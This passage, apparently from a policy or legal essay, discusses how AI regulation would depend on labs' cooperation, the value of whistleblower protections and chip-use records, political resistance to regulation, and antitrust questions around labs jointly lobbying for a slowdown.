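Even a law would depend partly on labs' cooperation. Regulators would rely on company staff to explain a training run's purpose and the resulting model's capabilities. METR's experience shows how much a lab may want to keep confidential. Reluctant labs would also have more reason to lobby for weak definitions or move work abroad. Whistleblower protections and independent records of chip use would help, because neither requires management to volunteer the facts.

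A law also needs a legislature willing to pass it. Huamani reports that in September, Trump dismissed calls for AI regulation as part of a "conspiracy" and warned that strict rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them. Several Democratic leaders and candidates wanted sweeping action, but most Republicans followed the president. Labs that want a slowdown can lobby for one together without breaking antitrust law, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to such lobbying.
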